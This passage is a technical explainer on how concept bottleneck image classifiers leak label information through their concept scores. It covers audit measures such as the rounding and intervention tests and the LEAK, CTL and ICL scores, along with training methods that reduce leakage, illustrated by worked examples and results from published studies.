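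A label predictor from a sequential model did better with scores from joint encoders, which it had never trained on, than with scores from its own encoder. The joint encoders could raise or lower the scores of ordinary concepts in ways that the predictor already associated with the right species, so they didn't need a private code. Freezing the label predictor would therefore not stop an encoder from learning to leak.

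The scores still differed enough between models that a small network could tell which of two models had produced a given set in 82% to 98% of cases, including when both models had the same settings.

To see which concepts changed most under joint training, the researcher also compared the entropy of each concept's annotations with the average difference between its joint and sequential scores. Low-entropy concepts, which are almost always absent or almost always present, tended to change more. A concept present in 2% of photographs has an entropy of about 0.14 bits, which leaves about 0.86 bits of even a hard unit's one-bit capacity unused. Such concepts should be the easiest to predict, so their larger deviations are harder to dismiss as ordinary error. But the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models, and a large deviation doesn't necessarily contain information about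 the species. An auditor could sensibly check rare concepts first, though the experiment doesn't show that they contain most of the leaked information.

The regularity may also be due largely to the shared starting point. Every pair of matching models began with the same pretrained features, so both could draw on the same useful information. Models that the researcher trained from scratch couldn't use each other's scores, but they were also much less accurate, so the comparison can't settle whether pretraining itself produces the match or whether any two competent models would converge. The work was still in progress and used a single dataset, so it doesn't show that two chest x-ray models from different hospitals would leak in the same way.

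## Measuring leakage in a trained concept model

An auditor can test for leakage in several ways, and the easiest doesn't need concept annotations. The others need annotated images, extra classifiers or estimates of mutual information, but they show more precisely which concept leaks and what it reveals. It makes sense to run the tests from easiest to hardest, since a clear failure on an early one may make the rest unnecessary.

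An invented model makes the tests easier to compare. Two concepts are each present in half of all images, independently of each other, and the label is "yes" if at least one is present. The model scores concept 2 as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. It scores concept 1 at 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present and 0.1 when both are absent. The label predictor uses only the score for concept 1 and outputs "yes" when that score is above 0.25. Every label is correct, every score rounds to the correct value and each concept has an AUC of 1, even though the score for concept 1 is enough on its own to determine the label.

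### Rounding the scores

The first test is to round every concept score to 0 or 1, pass the rounded scores to the label predictor and see how far accuracy falls. In the invented model, 0.4 becomes 0, so the model wrongly predicts "no" whenever only concept 2 is present. This happens in a quarter of all images, so accuracy drops from 100% to 75%.

The auditor can also train a new label predictor on the rounded scores. In the invented model, the new predictor would learn the correct rule from the two concepts and reach 100%, so this version of the test finds no gap. The original predictor used hidden information even though the rounded concepts were sufficient. Retraining therefore tests whether the concepts could support the task without leakage, and the auditor needs to keep the original predictor to test what the model actually does.

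A drop that appears only with the old predictor may instead occur because the predictor was never trained on exact zeros and ones and its thresholds don't suit them. This is a particular problem with logits, so the auditor should replace each one with a typical high or low value instead of 1 or 0.

### Concepts that should not predict the label

The next test needs concepts that have no bearing on the label. The auditor trains one small classifier to predict the label from the model's scores for those concepts, and another to predict it from their true values. If the first classifier is more accurate, the scores leak information about the label. The second classifier is needed because a concept that experts consider irrelevant may still correlate with the label in a particular dataset. The experiment in which two always-absent digit concepts helped a model tell odd from even was a test of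 this kind.

Often nobody knows which concepts are irrelevant, as the published version of *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* points out. Its LEAK score avoids the problem by sorting the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, it trains two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using predicted concepts and the other using true ones. It compares them by F1, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases:

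$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{pred}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,0), \qquad Z = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

$Z$ is the largest average gap possible, so LEAK runs from 0 to 1.

LEAK can depend on an arbitrary choice of which concept comes first. In the invented model, the two true concepts correlate equally with the label, so either could come first. If concept 1 does, its concept score predicts the label perfectly but the true concept can't, so LEAK is 1. If concept 2 does, LEAK is 0, because there is no gap at the first step, and by the second step the two true concepts together already determine the label. In general, LEAK is sensitive to leakage in weakly relevant concepts and may miss it in the most relevant ones. Because its classifiers are linear, it can also miss information encoded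 nonlinearly, such as middling scores for one label and extreme scores for the other.

The 2025 preprint used LEAK to compare a standard concept bottleneck model with several whose concept labels came from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict recorded gender from 39 other attributes. The standard model scored 0.41, and the others ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. In the standard model, the concepts "big lips" and "bald" seemed to add the most leakage. On the CUB bird photographs, no model scored above 0.10. A low score can also mean that a model has learned little. One model scored 0.06 on a set of synthetic 3D objects, but its label predictions were almost random.

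### Replacing predictions with true concepts

An auditor with reliable concept annotations can replace a growing number of predicted concepts with their true values and plot label accuracy at each step. Accuracy should rise if the model uses its concepts as named. If it falls, the label predictor was probably relying on information that the true values don't contain.

Parisini and colleagues summarize the end of this curve in an intervention score:

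$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{true}}$$

$A_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives all the true concepts. $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of a predictor of the same type trained on true concepts. The score is $A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{true}}$, which excludes errors that occur because this type of predictor can't represent the rule. For the invented model, the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

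Parisini and colleagues also found pairs of models that had nearly the same standard accuracy figures but responded very differently to intervention. The first pair below was trained on the task with three hidden numbers, in a version where they are weakly correlated. The others were trained on dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered 3D objects).

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | $S_{\text{int}}$ |
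|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Three numbers | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The last model looks perfect on both accuracy measures, but its label predictor loses about two thirds of its accuracy when given the correct concepts.

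A problem can show up in the middle of the curve or only at its end. *Measuring What Matters* includes tests of label-free models, which take their concept labels from CLIP, a network that rates how well a caption fits an image. On a set of skin lesion photographs with seven concepts, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image, then recovered to 68.8% after all seven. An auditor who checked only the two ends would have seen a loss of less than one percentage point. On 25 bird species, an auditor who stopped after up to ten corrections would have seen accuracy fall only from 84.8% to 83.3%, but correcting all 312 concepts brought it down to 44.5%. Models trained on human annotations gained accuracy from full correction on both datasets, though the bird result comes from a single training run.

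An intervention changes two things at once. It corrects wrong values, and it also replaces the model's detailed score with a plain yes or no. Rounding can separate these effects. *Measuring What Matters* repeated its interventions using each model's own rounded answers, so that no concept changed from present to absent or the reverse. The main test used images of fictional robots, which the models had to sort into two types by body parts such as head shape or antennae. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the same 12 concepts with annotated labels and with labels from CLIP:

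| Concept labels in training | Model | Own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated | Standard CBM | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Annotated | Concept embedding model | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Annotated | ECBM | −6.0 | +3.5 |
| CLIP | Label-free CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| CLIP | Concept embedding model | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| CLIP | ECBM | −44.5 | −43.2 |

With CLIP labels, most of the damage came from removing the detail in the scores rather than from correcting the concepts, which strongly suggests leakage. The figures cover only the robots altered in the test, which were selected because their predicted type was likely to change, so the effect across all robots was smaller.

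Poor performance under intervention doesn't always indicate leakage, though Parisini and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose an encoder guesses at random whether a robot has knees because it can't detect them. A label predictor trained on those guesses will learn to ignore them, so supplying the right answer later won't help. The intervention score will be positive even though nothing leaked. Parisini and colleagues are right that good performance doesn't rule out leakage, as concept embedding models show.

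*Measuring What Matters* reports a similar result when 87.5% of robots belonged to one type. The probabilistic model ProbCBM predicted that type for every robot, and correcting one concept left its accuracy at 87.5%. For concepts its encoder couldn't detect, ProbCBM had learned almost identical internal vectors for "present" and "absent", so correcting those concepts had little effect.

The supplied concept values also need to be accurate. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Correcting a standard model with the expert's answers produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but using the language model's answers produced only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An auditor who uses a language model in place of annotators could mistake the language model's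 errors for a fault in the audited model.

### Information beyond the true concepts

Intervention curves show that something is wrong but not how much information leaked or where. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) measures leakage as $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$, the information about the label that the predicted concepts provide beyond the true concepts. Makonnen and colleagues use the same quantity but estimate it differently.

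Ragkousis and Parbhoo first fit a decision tree that predicts the label from hard concepts. Each leaf collects the images that gave the same answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. They then check whether a soft score can split a leaf further. If it splits the leaf's images into two groups, containing shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them, the estimated leakage is the fall in uncertainty about the label:

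$$IG = H_{\text{leaf}} - (p_1H_1 + p_2H_2)$$

Here $H_{\text{leaf}}$ is the label's entropy in the whole leaf, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are its entropies in the two groups.

Suppose a leaf contains 100 knee x-rays, half of them severe. A soft score for bone spurs splits them into two groups of 50, one with 45 severe knees and the other with 5. Uncertainty about severity falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. The split shows the auditor which patients are affected and which score is responsible. The gain only approximates the leakage, because a leaf fixes only the concepts tested on the path to it. A search for the best split will also find some apparent gain in noise, so the auditor should confirm the gain on new images.

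Makonnen and colleagues instead train two classifiers, $q_a$ to predict the label from the predicted and true concepts together and $q_b$ to predict it from the true concepts alone. The estimate is the average difference between their log probabilities for the correct label on $N$ test examples:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 q_a(y_n\mid\hat c_n,c_n)-\log_2 q_b(y_n\mid c_n)\big]$$

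This quantity is zero in the invented model because the two true concepts already determine the label. The majority-vote concept labels for CUB also make it zero, since a predictor that Parisini and colleagues trained on them was 100% accurate. The measure therefore can't be used to compare models when the concept list is complete.

### Scores for single concepts and pairs

Parisini and colleagues avoid this problem by considering one concept at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much a predicted concept and its true value each reveal about the label:

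$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right), \qquad \text{CTL}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{CTL}_i$$

The invented model shows how this works. The label is "yes" in three quarters of cases, so $H(Y)\approx 0.811$ bits. If concept 1 is present, the label is certain. If it is absent, the label depends on a fair coin toss, concept 2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so

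$$I(C_1;Y) = 0.811-0.5 = 0.311\ \text{bits}$$

The model's score for concept 1 fully determines the label, so it carries 0.811 bits, an excess of 0.5 bits. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives $\text{CTL}_1 = 0.5/0.811 \approx 0.62$. Since concept 2 doesn't leak, the average for the model is 0.31.

These divisions make scores hard to compare across tasks. If the label were one of 200 equally common species, with an entropy of 7.6 bits, the same excess of 0.5 bits would give a score of only 0.07. Averaging across concepts can also hide a high score for a single concept. If one concept in 112 scored 0.62 and the others scored zero, the overall CTL would be below 0.006. An auditor should therefore look at the scores for individual concepts rather than rely on the average.

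The interconcept leakage score (ICL) tests whether two predicted concepts share more information than their true values do. It first scales the information that any two variables share by their entropies:

$$R(A,B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)H(B)}}$$

The score is the amount by which this figure is higher for the predicted concepts than for the true ones:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ R(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)-R(C_i,C_j)\big)$$

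The overall score averages this over all pairs. In the invented model, the true concepts are independent, so the second term is zero. The score for concept 1 takes three values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives it an entropy of 1.5 bits. It reveals concept 2 completely in half of cases and not at all in the rest, so the two scores share 0.5 bits of information. The ICL is $0.5/\sqrt{1.5\times 1}\approx 0.41$.

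Parisini and colleagues suggest calling one model leakier than another only if at least one of its two scores is clearly higher and neither is clearly lower. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, their criterion does not rank the models.

Both scores are meant to improve on older measures of "impurity". To calculate the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), the auditor trains small networks to predict each true concept $j$ from each learned unit $i$, and records the AUCs in a table $\pi(\hat C,C)$. A second table, $\pi(C,C)$, does the same using true concepts as inputs. The score measures the distance between the tables:

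$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi_{ij}(\hat C,C)-\pi_{ij}(C,C)\big)^2}$$

AUCs normally lie between 0.5 and 1, so entries differ by at most 0.5 and the factor $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score doesn't measure information about the label. Parisini and colleagues found that the score was well above zero for independently trained hard models, which they treat as free of leakage. They also found that repeated calculations on the same model varied widely. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* uses the name OIS for a different formula, based on feature importance in random forests, so auditors should check the formula before comparing OIS values from different papers.

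The Niche Impurity Score measures how well a concept can be predicted from groups of units that aren't supposed to represent it. It can in principle detect information spread across several units, which pairwise scores miss. But in tests by Parisini and colleagues, it was high even for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

### Predicting behavior under intervention

To see whether the scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues trained many soft and logit models with concept weights λ between 0.001 and 10. They then measured how closely each leakage score tracked the intervention score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship:

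| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers, weakly correlated | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three numbers, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
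| HAM10K skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL tracked the intervention score better than OIS did on all eight datasets. Parisini and colleagues say that ICL did too, but their figures show OIS slightly ahead of ICL on three. The scores performed worst on HAM10K, a medical task with 18 concepts, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score (0.49² ≈ 0.24), compared with about 70% on the easier version of 3dshapes.

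Even the higher correlations may overstate how useful the scores are to an auditor. The models' λ values ranged from almost no concept supervision to a great deal, and it is easier to rank such different models than two similar ones. The intervention score is also an imperfect standard, for the reasons above. CTL is a reasonable way to find suspicious models and concepts, but the figures don't support any particular value as a safe limit.

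### What the estimates depend on

The estimate from two classifiers depends on how good they are. A classifier's average loss equals the true uncertainty plus an excess for its own mistakes, so on average

$$\hat I = I(Y;\hat C\mid C) + \text{excess}_b - \text{excess}_a$$

The estimate is too high if the classifier given only the true concepts is weak, and too low if the classifier given more inputs overfits. Overfitting can make the estimate negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

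Makonnen and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with five labels. They varied how much information reached the label only through the leak, and checked whether the estimate fell as that amount shrank. It did in nearly all settings, but the estimate's reliability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most stable estimates. A simple neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests were the worst, often giving negative values or hardly responding to changes in leakage.

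Estimates became steadier as the dataset grew from 500 to 10,000 examples. They generally followed the expected trend more closely with 2,500 input features than with 500, and fell more consistently with 200 concepts than with 50. The experiments tested whether the estimate moved in the expected direction, not whether its value in bits was correct, so they better support using it to rank models than reading a result as "0.2 bits leaked". Makonnen and colleagues propose dividing the estimate by $I(X;Y\mid C)$, the most that the input could add, to give a fraction, but this would require a third classifier, whose errors would also affect the result.

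Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between each data point and its three nearest neighbors. This method was designed for continuous variables, so an auditor who applies it to yes-or-no concepts should check how the software handles ties. Shuffling the labels and running the estimator again is a useful control, because any information it still measures is an error.

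Replacing negative values with zero creates a small upward bias. If no concept leaks but each estimate has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation $s$, the average over many concepts is about $0.4s$ instead of zero, because only the negative errors are removed. The bias was probably small in the hard models that Parisini and colleagues tested, since their scores didn't differ significantly from zero. It could be much larger with a small audit set.

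Dimension causes a more serious problem, because estimators have different biases for a single number and for a 16-number vector, which makes subtracting one estimate from the other unreliable. For concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with true concepts and report the average of $I(\hat C_i;Y)/H(Y)$, where $\hat C_i$ is now the vector that the label predictor receives. No value of this score marks zero leakage, but the score can rank models whose vectors have the same length. Models with higher scores had higher label accuracy, but concept accuracy showed no such relationship.

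When Parisini and colleagues strengthened concept supervision in these models, the CTL and ICL of the displayed probabilities fell, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts than before. An auditor who scored only the displayed probabilities would have concluded that training had fixed the leak.

Training these models with simulated interventions can also make the vector for a concept's true state more informative about the label than the vector for its false state. A correction then helps partly because it selects the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and measure it as the difference in information about the label between the two vectors. They found it in the three-number task and CUB but not in the other three datasets.

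### When the label bypasses the concepts

ECBM, an energy-based model, learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, then searches for a combination that fits well. *Measuring What Matters* reports a CTL of only 0.0017 for ECBM, compared with 0.0523 for the standard model. The score is low because ECBM predicts the label from the image and switches to the concepts only when someone intervenes.

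The rounding test ranks these models in the opposite order. ECBM lost 6.0 points on the altered robots when its concepts were replaced with its own rounded answers, while the standard model lost nothing. The standard model's scores did carry extra information, which the CTL score measured, but its label predictor was trained on true yes-or-no values and didn't use it. The rounding test measures only information that the model uses, so it didn't detect this information.

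With concept labels from CLIP, the intervention curve clearly shows ECBM's bypass. Correcting at most one concept per robot reduced its accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%. A sudden fall at the first correction suggests that the model has switched to another way of computing the label. The auditor should then read the code to see what inputs the label predictor receives when no concepts are corrected.

### Rare inputs

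A rare trigger barely changes an average such as mutual information, and a rare feature that nobody planted can be just as easy to miss. Suppose one x-ray in 1,000 carries a hospital's stamp, and one concept score records the stamp and makes the model answer "severe". The stamp's entropy is

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001-0.999\log_2 0.999\approx 0.011\ \text{bits}$$

Recording the stamp can add at most 0.011 bits to the information the score carries about the label. With 12 concepts and an evenly split label, CTL therefore rises by at most 0.011/12, or about 0.001. That is less than ECBM's score of 0.0017, which already looked like zero. If half of the stamped knees are actually mild, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

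The audit data may not contain the stamp. A random sample of 1,000 x-rays has a 37% chance of including no stamped images, and the auditor needs about 3,000 x-rays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If she suspects the stamp, she can build a test set in which half of the images have it. The stamp's presence then has an entropy of 1 bit, and a score that records it will be easy to detect.

If she doesn't suspect a particular feature, she can still look at individual images instead of averages. The rounding test is suited to this because she can list every image whose predicted label changes when the scores are rounded, then look for something they share. In a set of 10,000 x-rays, about ten would carry the stamp, and she might well notice it if they all appeared on a short list. If someone planted a trigger that appears in none of her images, neither the list nor any of the scores will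 reveal it.

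## Reducing leakage and what each method costs

Most methods for reducing leakage either limit the information that concept scores can carry or remove the training incentive to put extra information in them. Both tend to lower label accuracy, and part of that loss is desirable. If a model reaches 95% accuracy with leakage but its true concepts support only 75%, a successful repair should lower accuracy to about 75%. The fair benchmark for a repaired model is therefore a label predictor trained on true concepts, rather than the original leaky model.

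### Hard concepts and independent training

The oldest fix combines hard concepts with independent training. The concept encoder isn't trained on errors in label prediction, so training doesn't reward it for using spare capacity in a long list of hard concepts to pass on extra information about the label. The label predictor is trained without graded concept scores, so it can't learn to use them.

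Some hard models round each score. The one Havasi and colleagues tested in 2022 instead draws 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts according to the encoder's probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions, so the exact probabilities still affect the result. In the earlier knee example, 75% of knees with bone spurs are severe, as are 25% of those without. Raising the spur probability from 0.90 to 0.97 therefore raises the predicted probability of a severe knee from 0.70 to 0.735. This difference is legitimate because it reflects only what spurs indicate about severity.

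Havasi and colleagues compared models on the CUB bird dataset and on hospital records of 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The concept lists for both datasets were complete. "Concepts" in the table means the share of cases in which the model got every concept right, which is a much stricter measure than the usual average.

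| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 classified 82.1% of birds correctly but almost never predicted all 112 concepts correctly. The hard model's label accuracy was about three points lower than that of the best soft model. The hard model improved as users corrected its concepts, whereas the jointly and sequentially trained soft models got worse.

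The hard model's lead in concept accuracy is harder to interpret. Leakage can't explain the gap between its 68.0% and the soft independent model's 48.1%, because both train their encoders on the same objective. Longer training might explain it, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the bird data and the soft one for 60. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.

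Using hard concepts lowers accuracy far more when the concept list is incomplete. Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of the 112 bird concepts and used the same kind of label predictor, a small network that yields logical rules, in each model. Accuracy was 56.1% with hard concepts, 65.2% with sequential training and 72.3% with joint training, compared with 84.4% for an unrestricted network.

### Averaging hard answers over dropout

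Rounding also discards real uncertainty. If a photograph doesn't show whether a bird's belly is striped, a hard concept must still be recorded as yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tried to keep this uncertainty using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and is normally used only during training. The researchers left dropout on at prediction time, ran the encoder repeatedly, rounded each output and averaged the results, so a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the runs produced a yes.

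They tested the method on artificial clusters of points and on the odd-or-even digit task in which both concepts are always absent:

| Task | Soft | Hard | Hard, averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, uninformative concept | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Digits, both concepts absent | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Clusters, concept slightly ambiguous for one label | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
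| Clusters, concept undecidable for one label | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

Accuracy on the first two tasks falls to chance, as it should. But plain hard concepts achieve this too, so the evidence for dropout comes from the last two rows, where uncertainty about the concept helps to predict the label. Averaging the unrounded scores over dropout did not stop the leakage, and accuracy on the first task stayed at 83.7%.

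Under the formal definition, the 95.2% result would involve task leakage, but the researchers count it as a legitimate use of uncertainty. If the two labels are equally common, a score that supports this accuracy carries at least 0.7 bits of information about the label, while the true concept carries almost none. The average is also a graded score again. Answers for points near a concept's boundary change from run to run, so the average still reveals something about how far those points are from the boundary, though it hides the distance for points far away.

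Later models represent uncertainty in more elaborate ways, but this doesn't in itself reduce leakage. ProbCBM, a probabilistic model, had the highest task leakage (0.108) of four designs in a single-run comparison in *Measuring What Matters*.

### Letting concepts inform one another

An ordinary hard model that can't tell whether an animal has fur or scales may give each a probability of 0.5, and a quarter of its sampled concept sets will then contain both. The autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues predicts concepts in order, using the image and the concepts already chosen:

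$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{k} p(c_k\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

Once a sample includes fur, the probability of scales drops to nearly zero.

When a user corrects one concept, the model has to update the concepts it predicted earlier as well as those that come later. Suppose it predicts fur before scales, and a user confirms that scales are present. The model weights each sample by how probable scales were given the earlier concepts in that sample. Samples with fur get a weight near zero, so confirming scales also removes fur.

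This model had the best concept accuracy in the first table and responded best to interventions. It nearly matched the leaky models' label accuracy on birds and slightly beat them on hospital records. Training took about seven times as long on the hospital records and five times as long on the birds.

The bird result partly reflects the majority-vote concept labels, since a few correct concepts can identify the species and therefore all the other concepts. That may be why the model gets every concept right almost as often (81.4%) as it gets the species label right (81.7%). It might predict a red wing because the beak and tail suggest a red-winged species, even if the wing is out of sight. In a newer comparison by Almudévar and colleagues, the autoregressive model's average concept accuracy on birds was 96.2%, against 96.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

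Stochastic concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2024, learn how concepts vary together instead of predicting them in a fixed order. In the same comparison, the autoregressive model was more accurate on birds (75.5% against 73.5%) and everyday objects (68.9% against 62.3%), but the stochastic model was more accurate on 50 kinds of animal (91.8% against 89.9%).

### A side channel and the completeness score

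When the list of named concepts lacks something the task needs, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns on its own, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The missing information then no longer has to be encoded in the named concepts. A small extra network estimates the unnamed concepts from the named ones, so a user can switch off the side channel and get a prediction based only on the named concepts.

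The model performed as well as a soft joint model trained on the same incomplete list of concepts when its side channel was on, and like a hard model without a side channel when it was off. On the hospital records, interventions worked as well as they did with a full list. On the bird data, they worked less well for the first one or two groups of concepts, but equally well after that.

The difference between the two modes gives a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain:

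$$\text{completeness}=\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

In the earlier knee example, bone spurs provide 0.19 bits about severity. If the x-ray fully determines severity, the total is 1 bit, so completeness is 0.19. In practice, the score is calculated from the model's own predictions with the side channel on and off. If the side channel learns poorly, the calculated total is too small and the concept list looks more complete than it is.

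Completeness can also reach 1 before label accuracy stops rising. For example, if the annotations record a belly color that the photograph doesn't show, adding that color to the list helps identify the bird. But leaving it out doesn't reduce completeness, because the image couldn't have provided it.

The completeness score describes the concepts and doesn't measure how the model uses them. Suppose the list of concepts is complete and the side channel copies the label. The extra network can predict the copied label from the named concepts, so completeness is 1 even though every prediction comes through the side channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, found that models trained only for accuracy rely on their side channels even when the concepts would be enough.

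Debot and Marra propose the Sidechannel Independence Score, which measures how often the predicted label stays the same when the side channel's content is replaced with values that don't depend on the image. For an audit, this is more useful than completeness, but it needs a large test set. They give a margin of error of 2 percentage points for 1,000 images, but their formula gives 4.3 points. A 2-point margin would take about 4,600 images.

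They also add a training penalty for differences between the two modes. In a linear model that predicted whether celebrities look young, this moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as gray hair and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. It also made models respond better to corrections. The penalty doesn't help when a linear label predictor can't represent the rule it needs. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, linear models were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. The penalty also doesn't affect leakage through the named scores, since a model can score 100% for independence from the side channel while its fur score encodes the species.

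### Trees that confine the leak

Ragkousis and Parbhoo turn their tree-based leakage measure into a mixed tree, which extends the leaves of the hard tree with the extra splits that graded scores make possible. The splits added at a leaf can use graded scores only for concepts already on the path to it. They also have to obey the same minimum group size as the hard tree, so they must come from the extra information in the scores.

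In one case the hard tree can't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The added split tests whether the probability of a solid breast pattern is above 70%. The researchers calibrate the probabilities first, so that concepts scored at 70% are present about 70% of the time. The reader can see the threshold and which birds it affects, and can ignore it.

The mixed tree is only slightly more accurate than the hard tree when the encoder trains without labels. On the reduced bird list, the hard tree reached 46.5%, the mixed tree reached 47.4%, and a tree that could use soft scores anywhere reached 55.6%. Concept accuracy was the same for all three. In predicting survival after intensive care, the trees reached 81.7%, 82.1% and 83.1%, respectively.

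Applying the same method to a jointly trained encoder exposes a leak but doesn't reduce it. On handwritten digits described by concepts such as length and thickness, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 83.2%, while concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. In a version with only three digits, 6 of 15 leaves gained extra splits, and one split supplied 0.97 bits of information about the label.

Interventions remain a problem inside these leaves. Both woodpeckers have the same true value for the breast concept, so replacing the score with that value sends them down the same branch. A user who corrects such a concept should go back to the hard tree's answer.

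### Penalizing extra information

Instead of rounding scores, Almudévar and colleagues penalize the encoder for giving different scores to images that share a concept value. They call the result a minimal concept bottleneck model. The penalty reduces $I(\hat C_i;X\mid C_i)$, the extra information that ordinary training leaves unconstrained. For yes-or-no concepts it comes down to a squared distance from a fixed target:

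$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i\big(\hat c_i(x)-t_i\big)^2,\qquad t_i=\begin{cases}+3 & \text{if the concept is present}\\-3 & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which masks small differences. In the cat and dog example, the fur and tail logits were about 0.36 apart, so with this much noise the two scores together would carry less than 0.05 bits of information about the animal.

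To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known factors from the concept list. They measured how much of the uncertainty about those factors the scores removed beyond what the true concepts did. Each cell below gives this extra information, then label accuracy, both in percent. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of everyday object and AwA2 has 50 kinds of animal.

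| Dataset | Ordinary model | Low penalty | Medium penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 100 | 2.5 / 100 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB birds | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

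The penalty removes the extra information completely on the two simple datasets, but hardly touches it on CIFAR-10.

The Shapes3D row shows that the measure can miss leakage. With a low penalty, the measured extra information was down to 2.5%, but the model still identified the object's shape every time, compared with 29.7% of the time for the autoregressive hard model. The measure covered only floor and wall color, and information about the shape itself was still getting through. A designer who tunes the penalty should therefore also check whether label accuracy has fallen to what true concepts support.

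Average concept accuracy fell by at most half a point. When users corrected only some of the concepts, the models with low and medium penalties performed best, except on AwA2, where all the models performed similarly. Corrections are also better defined than in an ordinary model, because the designer sets in advance the score that means a concept is "present".

### Why random words can work as well as concepts

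Many recent models have no annotated concepts. They score each concept by how closely its CLIP text embedding matches the image's CLIP embedding, and a linear classifier predicts the label from these scores. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) contains a proposition about what happens when the concepts in such a model are random.

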